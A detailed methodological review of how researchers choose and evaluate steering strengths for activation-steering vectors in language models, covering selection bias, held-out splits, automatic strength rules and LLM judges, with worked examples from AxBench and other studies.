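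No study appears to have directly compared inspection with selection on separate data. Raj comes closest. He chose among nine strengths using 68 to 300 questions for each behaviour, then measured the chosen settings on new questions. The average effect was 0.125 on the original questions and 0.124 on the new ones, so selection bias was negligible. This is expected with so many questions, and it is little evidence of how large the bias would be for a person who reads only five texts.

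In a simple, direct comparison, several readers would each choose a strength for the same vector after reading a handful of texts, and a fixed rule would choose one using a larger selection set. Each chosen strength would then be tested on a held-out set, to show how much worse the readers' choices performed than the rule's. Separately, comparing the readers' original ratings with new ratings of the same strengths would show how much the original ratings were exaggerated.

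## What does choosing strength on separate prompts fix?

The obvious remedy for selection bias is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and score it on a held-out set. AxBench, the benchmark Wu and colleagues released in 2025, works this way, and several later steering studies copied its design.

### Five instructions to choose, five to score

Wu and colleagues compared methods at two layers in each of two Gemma models, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are machine-written descriptions of SAE features, such as references to rental services and their equipment. For each concept and each steering method, the procedure runs as follows:

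1. Draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests to chatbots.
2. Generate up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 strengths.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini rate every text.
4. Find the strength with the highest average score on five of the instructions.
5. Report the average score at that strength on the other five.

This takes 70,000 texts per method and layer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2:

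overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. Because any zero makes the overall score 0, a fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept scores 0, and so does a string of concept words. Strengths that are too low or too high therefore score close to 0.

Under this formula a text can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every text without a zero rating scores at least 1, so the share of such texts can't exceed the average score. The last column of the table shows this upper limit on how often each method worked at all.

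| Method | Average overall score | Texts with no zero rating, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 89% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 54% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 24% |
| SAE features | 0.165 | 17% |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains a direction to detect a concept and steer towards it at the same time. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and there was no strength to choose.

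### What the split repairs

Testing the chosen strength on new prompts removes the upward bias that comes from reporting the winning score. Suppose that only two strengths work for some concept. At the better one, a quarter of texts score 1.2 and the rest score 0, so the true average is 0.30. At the worse one, a tenth of texts score 1.2, so the true average is 0.12. A researcher tries both on five prompts and keeps the one with the higher score, picking at random if they tie. If the noise at the two strengths is independent, the winning score on those five prompts will average 0.34, which is higher than either true average. On five new prompts, the chosen strength will average 0.25.

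The split removes the inflation, so 0.25 is a correct estimate of the score this procedure achieves. It is below 0.30 because five prompts pick the worse strength about 28% of the time. With 15 prompts, this falls to about 14%. AxBench therefore measures each method together with a five-prompt search for its strength, and a method loses points whenever the search picks a worse one. Prompting can't lose points this way, which may explain a little of its lead, but hardly the gap between 0.894 and 0.239.

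A wrong choice of strength does the most harm where the usable range is narrow. Wu and colleagues show three answers to a question about natural selection, steered with ReFT-r1 towards positive sentiment. At a strength of 0.2, the judge found no trace of the concept. At 1.0, the answer scored 1.2 overall. At a strength of 1.2, the text was still fluent but was about picnics and laughter instead of natural selection.

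Averaging over 500 concepts makes the comparison between methods much less noisy. Even if scores varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average would have a standard error of only about 0.02. At the earlier layer in each model, difference of means beat SAE features by 0.12 and 0.13, far more than noise. At the later layers it led by only 0.03 and 0.02, so the two methods were nearly level there.

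This averaging doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one concept. Wu and colleagues found that the best strength varies by concept, and each concept still has only five texts per strength for choosing the strength and five texts for checking the result. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a 2025 study of 90 SAEs, kept the five-and-five split but tried only six strengths. Trying fewer strengths makes it less likely that the chosen one scored best by chance, but more likely that the search misses a narrow usable range.

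### SAE features, scored again

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench's low score for SAE features, claiming in their paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. On several sets of concepts, their SAE features matched AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. In AxBench, LoRA had scored 0.60 and 0.58 at the two layers of the larger Gemma model, while SAE features had scored 0.19 and 0.14. The new SAE scores were still lower than those for prompting.

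Both studies chose strengths on separate prompts, so selection bias doesn't explain the difference. But much else had changed.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Machine-written feature descriptions | Tags from Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" |
| Features | The feature that each description belongs to | Up to 50 of the best matches between a feature and a tag |
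| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Clamp the feature |
| Layers (Gemma-2-9B) | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Strengths | 14, relative to the highest activation | 20, from 100 to 575 |
| Prompts for each choice | 5 | 15 |
| Prompts for each score | 5 | 5, repeated over 40 splits |

The judge used the same three ratings and formula. It is listed in the reply as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another, so it is unclear whether it was the same model.

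Jørgensen and Hansen list the strength search as one difference from AxBench, mistakenly writing that AxBench used one strength for all features while they chose one for each. Wu and colleagues state in AxBench that they chose a strength separately for each concept. The searches differ because Jørgensen and Hansen used three times as many prompts per choice and a different list of strengths.

The search probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their old descriptions, and the scores were close to AxBench's. Steering improved when they kept the old descriptions but used the features their own method had picked, so the choice of feature mattered. Clamping is an unlikely explanation, since it did worse than adding the direction in AxBench (0.088 against 0.165).

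The new concepts were probably easier as well. Prompting also scored higher on them, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, because they took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. If the simpler labels helped prompting, they might have helped LoRA too.

The reply also involved tuning that the split between prompts doesn't cover. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the thresholds of their matching method by hand, looking at results from layer 32 and seven forums. They didn't use layer 17 or four other forums for this, so results there are a fairer test. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

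The two studies show how much a ranking can depend on tuning choices other than strength. SAE features scored below difference of means with one way of picking features and concepts, and close to fine-tuning with another. Each score is a fair estimate for its own set-up, but not a measure of how good SAE features are in general.

### A third group of examples

AxBench splits its prompts into two sets, but a steering study can use data for three purposes: building the vector, choosing its strength and measuring the result. A vector tends to work best on the examples used to build it, because it picks up some of their accidental features. A strength chosen on those examples may therefore not suit other prompts, where the vector tends to be less effective.

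Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, kept all three apart. They wanted to move three small models towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, as measured by the World Values Survey. They used 600 short dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The model's probabilities for the two answers gave it a position on a two-dimensional map of values, where each country also has one. The team set aside 300 dilemmas for testing and used the rest in three steps:

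1. They built a preliminary vector from 180 dilemmas.
2. On the other 120, they tried strengths from 0 to 0.6 and kept the one that brought the model closest to the target country.
3. They rebuilt the vector from all 300 and kept the strength.

They measured the distance on the 300 test dilemmas only after choosing the strength. For the Qwen model and India, the chosen strength was 0.35. A detailed description of an Indian person in the prompt reduced the distance from 3.59 to 2.40, and adding the vector reduced it to 0.63.

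The results for the Gemma model and Denmark show why the untouched test set was useful. Prompting with the description alone reduced the model's distance from Denmark from 2.14 to 1.19. Adding steering raised it again, to 1.63 with one version of the vector and 2.09 with the other. The search could have chosen a strength of zero, but strengths of 0.06 and 0.54 had done best on the 120 selection dilemmas. The uncertainty in these distances is large, so some of the reversal may be chance. If the team had reported only the selection results, readers would have seen no sign of a problem.

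The design has two small flaws. Rebuilding the vector can change its length and direction, so the strength was chosen for a slightly different vector. Dang and colleagues also picked the layers using all 300 training dilemmas, including the 120 they later used to choose the strength. Both flaws could make the chosen setting worse, but they don't inflate the result because neither involved the test dilemmas.

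### Using the held-out set too often

A held-out set loses its value once someone uses its results to make choices. Suppose a researcher scores a vector on the held-out prompts, dislikes the score, switches to another layer and scores it again. After ten rounds, the researcher has used the held-out prompts to choose the layer, so the best of the ten scores is biased upwards, as the best score in any other search would be.

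*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem. Ordinary corrections for multiple testing assume that the analyst fixed the list of tests before looking at the data, but here each test depends on the result of the one before. The paper gives tuning a method's settings as a prominent example.

Its solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to steering, it would work like this:

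1. The researcher does anything they like with the selection prompts, then asks how a setting performs on the held-out prompts.
2. The algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the selection score. The researcher learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
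4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The researcher can't easily tune to the held-out prompts because the answers reveal so little about them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the researcher can safely ask can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

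The proof requires far more data than steering studies have. With the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95% confidence and a budget of one, would take about 1.4 million held-out prompts. That is a worst-case figure, and the algorithm may work well with many fewer, but it is of little use to a study with five held-out prompts per concept.

New prompts are easy to get, so steering researchers can use one held-out set while developing a method and write or draw a fresh one for the final measurement. Overfitting is harder to avoid on public benchmarks. If a team keeps only the changes to its method that raise its AxBench score, it is tuning on AxBench, even if every run uses separate instructions to choose the strength and to measure the result.

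### Prompts unlike the test prompts

A random split makes the held-out prompts resemble the selection prompts, so the resulting score applies only to prompts of that kind. In the cultural-values study, one language model wrote all 600 dilemmas from the same template, so the test set can't show how the steered models would handle an open question about religion.

For each method, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose a single strength on English instructions, then applied it to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, difference-of-means steering raised the concept rating by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But it did roughly twice as much damage in the other languages, lowering the relevance rating by 0.61 instead of 0.27 and the fluency rating by 0.58 instead of 0.26. Steering kept only 46% of its overall benefit, while a prompt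 asking for the concept kept all of its own.

Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods in this comparison, and fluency did for 9. A strength that is acceptable in English can therefore be too high in Korean, and testing on more English prompts would not reveal this. Someone who knows where the model will be used has to add prompts typical of that setting to the held-out set.

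The study chose each strength on the same English prompts it used to compute the English score, and it acknowledges that this may make the score somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small because each choice was based on an average over many concepts.

### Unequal effort

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't make a comparison fair if researchers searched more thoroughly for one method's best strength than for another's. If they try 20 strengths for one method and three for another, they are more likely to find a good one for the first, and its held-out score will tend to be higher as a result.

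*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tried the same few strengths for every competing method that had a comparable setting. Most of these strengths came from an earlier paper on one of those methods. The range was narrow, and difference-of-means steering, which often improved with strength on one of the tests, might have done better above it. But the paper also reported each competitor's best result for each model and task, which favours the competitors. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

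Published settings sometimes show that a search was too narrow. When the chosen strength is at the end of the range, a better one may lie beyond it. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering affects safety-related behaviour, the strengths chosen most often had sizes of 1.0 and 3.0, the lowest and highest used.

AxBench has a subtler imbalance, because Wu and colleagues tuned some methods for detecting concepts rather than for steering. For the methods that can do both, they picked the training settings, such as the learning rate, that gave the best detection. Good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. When they picked SAE features by how well they detected a concept, the steering score was 0.157, slightly lower than the 0.165 for the original features. Some trained methods might therefore have scored higher with settings tuned for steering. The ten concepts used for tuning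 also appear among the 500, but that overlap is too small to distort the averages much.

### Letting every prompt do both jobs

With only 20 prompts, a fixed split wastes data because the prompts used to choose the strength don't count toward the final score. Nested cross-validation avoids this by rotating which prompts are held out. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that an inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the result. For steering, a researcher could divide the 20 prompts into four groups of five, set one group aside, choose the strength on the other 15 prompts and score that strength on the five. After four rounds, every prompt has been held out once.

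The four rounds may choose different strengths, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice, rather than how well any one strength works. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes this point about classifiers, where the test evaluates the selection algorithm rather than one fixed model. If the rounds choose 3, 3, 4 and 3, the choice is fairly stable, but 1, 6, 3 and 8 would suggest that we can't tell the strengths apart using these prompts.

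In most of machine learning, choosing settings on repeated splits takes a lot of computation. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of models to train as the product of the outer rounds, the inner rounds and the number of settings, so five outer rounds, three inner rounds and 20 settings mean training 300 models. Choosing the strength of a finished vector requires no training. Once the researcher has generated and scored a text for every prompt at every strength, each new split requires only arithmetic. This let Jørgensen and Hansen use 40 splits per feature, all from the same 400 texts. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on any one division of the prompts, but it doesn't add information about new prompts. If the researcher also uses the same prompts to choose the layer or build the vector, those steps must be repeated within each split too, which takes more computation.

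Studies differ on how much bias this removes. *RobustModelMaker* cites work on small samples in which ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy more as the search grew, while nested cross-validation removed the inflation but gave noisier estimates. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no bias when it applied nested cross-validation to classifiers that read a language model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the nested and ordinary scores were 0.905 and 0.910 for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another. But the ordinary scores came from one fixed setting instead of the best of the ten in the search, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much a search can inflate a score.

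*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the extra loop is often unnecessary for choosing a model. Someone who only wants a strength to use can take the one with the best average over all 20 prompts. Its inflated score becomes a problem when they report it or compare methods whose scores are inflated by different amounts. The extra loop also can't repair bad data. For example, if two paraphrases of one question fall into different groups, the held-out prompts are no longer really new.

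### Reporting the whole sweep

A researcher can also publish the results at every strength, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single chosen strength. Wu and colleagues plotted the concept rating against the instruction rating as strength rose. The instruction rating fell steadily for every method. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layers, while at the later layers it mostly kept rising. For any given instruction rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating of the steering methods. Its lead on these two measures therefore doesn't depend on which strength they selected using the five instructions.

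Comparing methods across a range of strengths, instead of at one selected strength, can also change the conclusion. Some recent methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score at selected strengths. One of them, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies the steering strength from token to token. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* plotted the concept rating against the average of eleven kinds of damage, including lost knowledge and weaker refusals. On those curves, none of these methods was clearly better than prompting.

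Readers can still introduce selection bias by picking the highest point of a published sweep, and a curve averaged over 500 concepts doesn't show the best strength for any one of them. The sweep and the held-out score are therefore more useful together. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of models that write by refining a whole text in steps, reports the chosen strength beside each method's score and gives every method's full curve in an appendix. Readers can then check whether the chosen strength sits on a broad plateau, where a slightly different choice would have changed little, or on a narrow peak.

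## Which rules can set the strength without a human reader?

A published sweep shows the whole trade-off, but anyone using the vector still has to pick one strength. A program can choose it if someone specifies what to measure and when to stop. Depending on the rule, the program either generates steered text and checks it for damage or calculates the strength from the model's activations without using any steered text.

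### Stopping just short of breakdown

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models that write out long chains of working before they answer. They added SAE features to make a model use a particular strategy, such as going back over an earlier step. For each feature, they set the strength as follows:

1. Take a partial solution from a validation set of 50 responses to competition mathematics problems, and steer its continuation at α = 15.
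2. If the text repeats itself, lower α by 1 and generate again.
3. Stop at the first strength without repetition and record it.
4. Average the recorded strengths over the validation set, and use that average on all test problems.

The rule needs only a feature, some prompts and a way to detect repetition. It assumes that stronger steering is better until the text starts repeating itself, but Bas and Novak found that trait scores can peak and then fall as the strength increases. Text can also drift off topic without repeating itself.

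Averaging can also set a strength at which some responses become repetitive. Suppose four validation responses give strengths of 15, 14, 8 and 7. The average is 11, but two of the four already showed repetition at 11 during the search.

On new problems, steering made the intended strategy more evident in 76% of mathematics cases and 87% of science cases. But the judges mainly compared how often the strategy appeared, so a text that often repeated the phrase "another approach" might have scored well.

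Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, avoided the average by searching separately for each input. They steered models to rewrite a text in another author's style. Their program rejects an output if it ends in a repeated passage, reaches the length limit with no sign of finishing, or has token probabilities that suggest collapse. The search then works like this:

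1. On one sample, use a binary search between 0 and 1 to find the highest strength that gives an acceptable text.
2. For each new input, start from the average of the strengths found so far.
3. If the output is acceptable, raise α in steps of 0.05 until one fails, then go back a step. If it isn't, lower α until one passes.
4. Search close to that value for the strength with the highest score, where

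score = α × (length of the output) / (1 + collapse penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered model's probabilities move away from the unsteered model's, and shrinks when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

On development data, no fixed strength scored well on both style and meaning. Similarity to the target style peaked near α = 0.5, and similarity to the original meaning fell sharply beyond that. Searching for a separate strength for each input matched the peak style score of 0.48 and kept the meaning score at 0.69, which the paper reports as a better trade-off than any fixed strength tested.

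The rule searches for the strongest steering that passes the checks, but does not itself measure style or meaning. Its last step also favours longer outputs, although length has no obvious connection with style. Because each search starts from the average of earlier results, processing the same texts in a different order can change the strengths chosen for them. The search also requires several generations for every input, which would slow down a product that answers users directly.

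### Setting a standard for coherence

To compare steering methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested each one at the strength where its text reached the same target coherence. They found this strength by binary search, using a set of questions and an LLM judge that rates coherence from 0 to 100. The search starts with strengths from 0 to 10 and tries the midpoint. If average coherence is above the target, it continues with the upper half of the range, and otherwise with the lower half. It stops when the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten halvings, or after a set number of steps. The researchers then estimated the trait score at the target by interpolating between the scores at the nearest coherence levels above and below it.

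The search ignores the trait score, so it is unlikely to pick a strength because its trait score was high by luck. But the result depends on the target. Heyman and Vandeputte used two targets, a coherence of 80 and the coherence the model reached when prompted for the trait. The table gives average trait scores for three kinds of vector in Qwen2.5-7B. They added each vector at constant strength in a single layer, and only to the answer's tokens.

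| Origin of the vector | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Training to imitate prompted activations | 73.5 | 50.5 |
| Training to make prompted answers likely | 70.9 | 52.3 |

The ranking of the methods reverses completely between the two coherence targets. At a target of 80, the gaps are small enough that noise may explain them, but when the target is prompting's coherence, difference of means is far behind. In two Llama models, difference of means came last at both targets.

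The binary search also assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. Even if it does, a low coherence target can select a poor strength. For some methods, Heyman and Vandeputte found a range of strengths where the trait score and coherence both fell as strength rose. If the target is reached in that range, the selected strength is worse on both measures than a weaker one.

On a test of formatting instructions, they fixed α at 1 for their own methods and for constant steering instead of matching coherence, to be fair to an earlier method that sets its strength in a special way. At that strength, a constant vector in one layer had almost no effect in three of the four models. One model followed 11.6% of instructions with the vector and 11.9% without it, and its coherence barely changed. The strength may have been too low, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how well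 constant steering can work.

For the *Typhoon* installation, Wei and colleagues used a minimum coherence instead of a target. They tested all 28 layers of the model at eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the activation norm, which gives 224 settings. At each setting, the model continued five calm and five stormy passages from the novella, steered in both directions. This produced 4,480 texts, or 20 per setting. The program then filtered and chose:

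1. An LLM judge rated the coherence of each text from 1 to 5.
2. The program discarded settings with an average of 2.5 or less.
3. A probe, which is a simple linear model trained to predict the artist's storm ratings from activations, scored what remained.
4. The program kept eight coherent settings whose probe scores came closest to evenly spaced points between calm and storm.

The team needed eight settings because the installation has to cover the whole range of weather. They added the filter because the probe alone could rate broken text as an extreme storm.

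To check the judge, they had it rate 259 of Conrad's own passages, which averaged 4.91. This is good evidence that the judge doesn't mistake difficult literary prose for incoherence, but it doesn't show that the judge gives bad text a low rating. The judge may also have recognised a famous book. The eight chosen settings averaged 3.5. The threshold of 2.5 was lenient, because the judge's instructions describe a 2 as "frequently disjointed, repetitive, or confusing" and a 3 as mostly readable but uneven.

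The filter tested single continuations of Conrad's prose, but in the installation the model continues its own output for hundreds of steps. At each step, the team's adaptive method generates a candidate passage with each of the eight settings and selects the one whose probe score is closest to the intended weather. In runs of 529 steps, a judge rated 58% of the selected passages degenerate. A setting can therefore pass the filter and still produce poor text in a long run.

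The same probe selected the passages and measured the result, so the reported correlation of 0.96 with the intended weather is circular. The team acknowledged this and had the artist rate 182 passages in shuffled order. His ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the intended weather under adaptive steering and only 0.29 when the weather was described in the prompt, so steering clearly worked by a measure that didn't depend on the probe. But the probe sometimes scored text that had drifted away from the story as calm. When the team rejected degenerate passages before choosing, the probe's correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

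### Calculating the strength from activations

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) sets the strength of an SAE feature to its average activation on samples where the model succeeded at tasks with known outcomes. If a feature averages 4 on those samples, the method adds 4 times the feature's direction. It doesn't search over strengths, so it needs no stopping condition.

They tested the rule by multiplying its strengths by factors from 0 to 2 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model steered towards refusing harmful requests.

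| Multiple of the natural strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

In a single run, the natural strength was sensible and well below the point of collapse. The paper calls it Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting improves one measure without making another worse, but this is also true of 0 and 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 1 makes the model refuse about 6 more of every 100 harmful requests and about 12 more of every 100 safe ones. We can't determine from activations whether the gain is worth the additional refusals of safe requests.

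The rule also needs a way to turn a feature's activations on many tokens into one number. In a separate comparison, the model refused 67.5% of harmful requests when the rule used the highest activation in each answer and 0% when it used the mean, compared with 44.6% without steering. The choice also affected which features the method selected, so strength may not explain the whole difference. On long mathematics problems, the highest activation gave strengths that were too large, so the team used the mean. Even then, when they steered one feature per layer, accuracy averaged 40% and varied widely between runs, compared with 54% without steering. The paper says that its method needs no tuning for each task, but switching from the highest activation to the mean probably counts as tuning.

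Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set a new strength for every token, based on how far its activation can move before it becomes unusual. They collect activations from prompts where the model shows the wanted behaviour and from prompts where it doesn't, and compress them to a few dimensions. They then measure distance from the centre of the wanted group in units of that group's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance). The limit is the distance that contains 95% of the group. At each token, the rule takes

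α = the largest value for which the distance of h + αv from the centre is within the limit

This is a quadratic equation, so the program can solve it without trying different strengths. Suppose, in one dimension, that an activation lies 3 standard deviations below the centre, each unit of α raises it by 2 standard deviations, and the limit is 2 standard deviations either side of the centre. The largest permitted α is 2.5, which moves the activation past the centre to the far edge of the permitted range. An activation at the centre gets α = 1. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the rule uses the one that brings it closest.

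The team compared this with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 in six models writing open-ended text. When they steered towards short-sighted choices, the adaptive rule corrected more answers than either fixed strength in five models and tied with one of them in the sixth. On harmful requests, it beat a fixed strength of 1 in only three models. The fixed strength also gave lower perplexity in all six, which means that its text was more predictable. (Low perplexity is usually a good sign, but repetitive text is predictable too.)

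Part of the adaptive rule's advantage may come from steering more strongly. In the smallest Gemma model, its average strength across layers and tokens was 0.33 for short-sighted choices, against 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. For harmful requests, the averages were much closer (0.12 and 0.08). Testing a range of fixed strengths would show how much of the gain comes from adapting to each token.

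The limit also offers incomplete protection. It comes from the last tokens of prompts, but the rule applies it to tokens the model is generating. The compressed dimensions keep only 40% of the variation in the activations, so a push can make an activation unusual in the other 60% without changing the measured distance.

### One sweep, three answers

These rules can select different strengths even when they use the same data. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 100. The last column is the harmonic mean of the concept and coherence scores, a version of AxBench's best-score rule with two ratings instead of three.

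| Strength | Concept | Coherence | Texts that repeat | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 92 | none | 33 |
| 4 | 45 | 80 | none | 58 |
| 6 | 70 | 64 | none | 67 |
| 8 | 78 | 45 | none | 57 |
| 10 | 50 | 12 | all | 19 |

Lowering the strength from 10 until repetition stops gives 8. Choosing the strength that matches a coherence of 80 gives 4, and choosing the one with the highest harmonic mean gives 6. The convention of using the smallest strength with a clear effect might give 2.

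None of these answers is a mistake. A strength of 8 might suit an experiment on whether the vector can produce the concept at all, while 4 would suit a chatbot better. The rules differ in how much coherence they give up for more of the concept, and the sweep doesn't show how much loss is acceptable.

Changing the threshold within a single rule has the same effect. If a program discards strengths below a minimum coherence and keeps the one with the highest concept score, a minimum of 40 gives a strength of 8, a minimum of 60 gives 6 and a minimum of 75 gives 4, so this rule can reproduce all three answers. The two-step proposal from Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory has a similar limit on damage. With matched coherence, raising the coherence target from 80 to 90 moves the strength to about 2.3 and cuts the concept score from 45 to about 24. The harmonic mean has no threshold, but weighting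 concept and coherence equally is also a choice.

### What people still decide

Researchers have to set several values before any of these programs can run.

| Rule | Values set by people |
|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Starting strength of 15, steps of 1, what counts as repetition |
| Tran and colleagues | Limits for rejecting a text, steps of 0.05, three weights in the collapse penalty |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Target coherence, range from 0 to 10 |
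| Wei and colleagues | Minimum coherence of 2.5, eight strengths to test |
| Cho and colleagues | Multiple of 1, highest or mean activation |
| Vogels and colleagues | 95% limit, 40% of variation kept, minimum accuracy for steering a layer |

Some of these values came from looking at results. Fang and colleagues started at 15 because they had found higher strengths often caused repetition, so a response that could tolerate 20 still counts as 15 in the final average. Wei and colleagues also built a vector to steer away from degenerate text, saw that stronger steering made the text less clean, and chose gentle settings for that vector. Vogels and colleagues found that their rule worked best when the compressed activations kept between 30% and 42% of the variation, and their main results use 40%. If they chose 40% because of that finding, the main results are slightly optimistic, since the tests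 overlapped.

Automation still helps because another team can run the same program and check the choice, which they can't do with someone's impression of ten texts. The result may vary a little if the model samples its tokens at random, as it did in Heyman and Vandeputte's search. Researchers can also settle on the program and its thresholds before generating any text with a new vector.

A program can also choose a strength for each of a hundred random vectors by the same rule it uses for the real steering vector, which makes a fair random-vector control practical. Few people would read enough text to do that themselves.

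Automatic rules run quickly, so it is easy to try several rules and thresholds and report whichever gives the best result. Readers can't detect this from even a precise description of the reported rule. A small multiverse analysis, giving the chosen strength and its score under several reasonable thresholds, would help readers see how much the result depends on the threshold.

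## Can an automated judge replace the human reader?

An LLM judge can rate thousands of texts, and several rules for setting steering strength depend on its ratings. On a single text, the judges tested so far agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Their ratings are good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of texts, but are weak evidence when there are only a handful. Some of a judge's errors are also in the same direction every time, so rating more texts doesn't remove them.

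### What the judge reads

AxBench sends each text to GPT-4o-mini three times, with a different prompt and different information each time.

| Rating | What the judge receives | What the prompt tells it to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept and the text | Grammar, logical coherence |
| Instruction | The instruction and the text | Grammar, coherence, informativeness |
| Fluency | Only the text | Completeness, relevance, informativeness |

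The judge writes a short explanation and then rates the text 0, 1 or 2. Wu and colleagues found that asking for the explanation first worked much better than asking for the rating alone. They also tried a single prompt that covered both the instruction and the concept, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the text followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well with fragments that touch on the concept and the instruction but make no sense.

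None of the three prompts covers factual accuracy. A fluent answer on the right topic can contain an invented fact and still get full marks, so researchers can't use these ratings to find the steering strength at which a model starts making things up.

Small differences in a judge prompt's wording can also change what a rating means. In AxBench, a concept that appears "minimally or awkwardly" gets a 1, and a 2 requires more natural integration. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* says its prompts follow AxBench's, but in its printed concept prompt, a concept that isn't obvious gets a 1 and one that is clearly and effectively included gets a 2. A clumsy but unmistakable mention should get a 1 under AxBench's prompt and could easily get a 2 under the other.

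### Traits and coherence from 0 to 100

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced another common scoring method in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which steer a model towards character traits such as malice or sycophancy. The judge scores each answer twice from 0 to 100, once for how strongly it shows the trait and once for coherence. Both prompts include the user's question, and the first also defines the trait.

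Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used this method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their program takes the 20 tokens the judge is most likely to write next, keeps the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and averages them, weighted by probability. If the judge puts a probability of 0.5 on 80, 0.3 on 70 and 0.2 on 60, the score is 73. This separates texts that would get the same round number if the program recorded only the number the judge writes.

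The coherence score is necessary because the trait score alone can favour the worse text, as one of their examples shows. A Qwen model had instructions to be funny, and a user asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, the answer scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. At α = 1, humour rose to 91.2, but coherence fell to 45.6 and the advice turned into a jumble of film references.

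Standard tests would have been a poor substitute for the coherence judge. Izawa and colleagues found that, for every persona except hallucination, steering changed MMLU scores by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably track coherence either. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell only at strengths higher than those that had already made the text incoherent.

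However, the coherence prompt has its own flaw. It requires an answer with "no hallucinations" for a score of 100, yet a note in it allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A judge could therefore lower the coherence score for hallucinations, even when testing a vector meant to produce them. Heyman and Vandeputte used this prompt for the persona traits in their comparison, so the problem could affect the steering strengths they matched on coherence.

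Other studies define "coherence" more narrowly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) defines it as fluency, structure and grammar, and accepts only steering strengths that keep at least 90% of the baseline's score. A threshold that works with one definition may be too strict or too lenient with the other.

### How closely judges and people agree

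Izawa and colleagues had three people compare pairs of texts and choose the one that showed more of a trait or was more coherent. Their choices matched the judge's scores 92.8% of the time for traits and 91.7% for coherence, where guessing would give 50%. But the team had picked easy pairs, in which the judge had scored one text above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. Texts from neighbouring strengths are usually much more alike. Even with these large gaps, agreement on coherence was only 80% for two of the six personas, though each had just ten pairs.

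*Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports a harder test of AxBench's judge, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts from six methods. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. These estimates are rough, because with only 30 texts, a correlation of 0.58 for a single rater has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.78.

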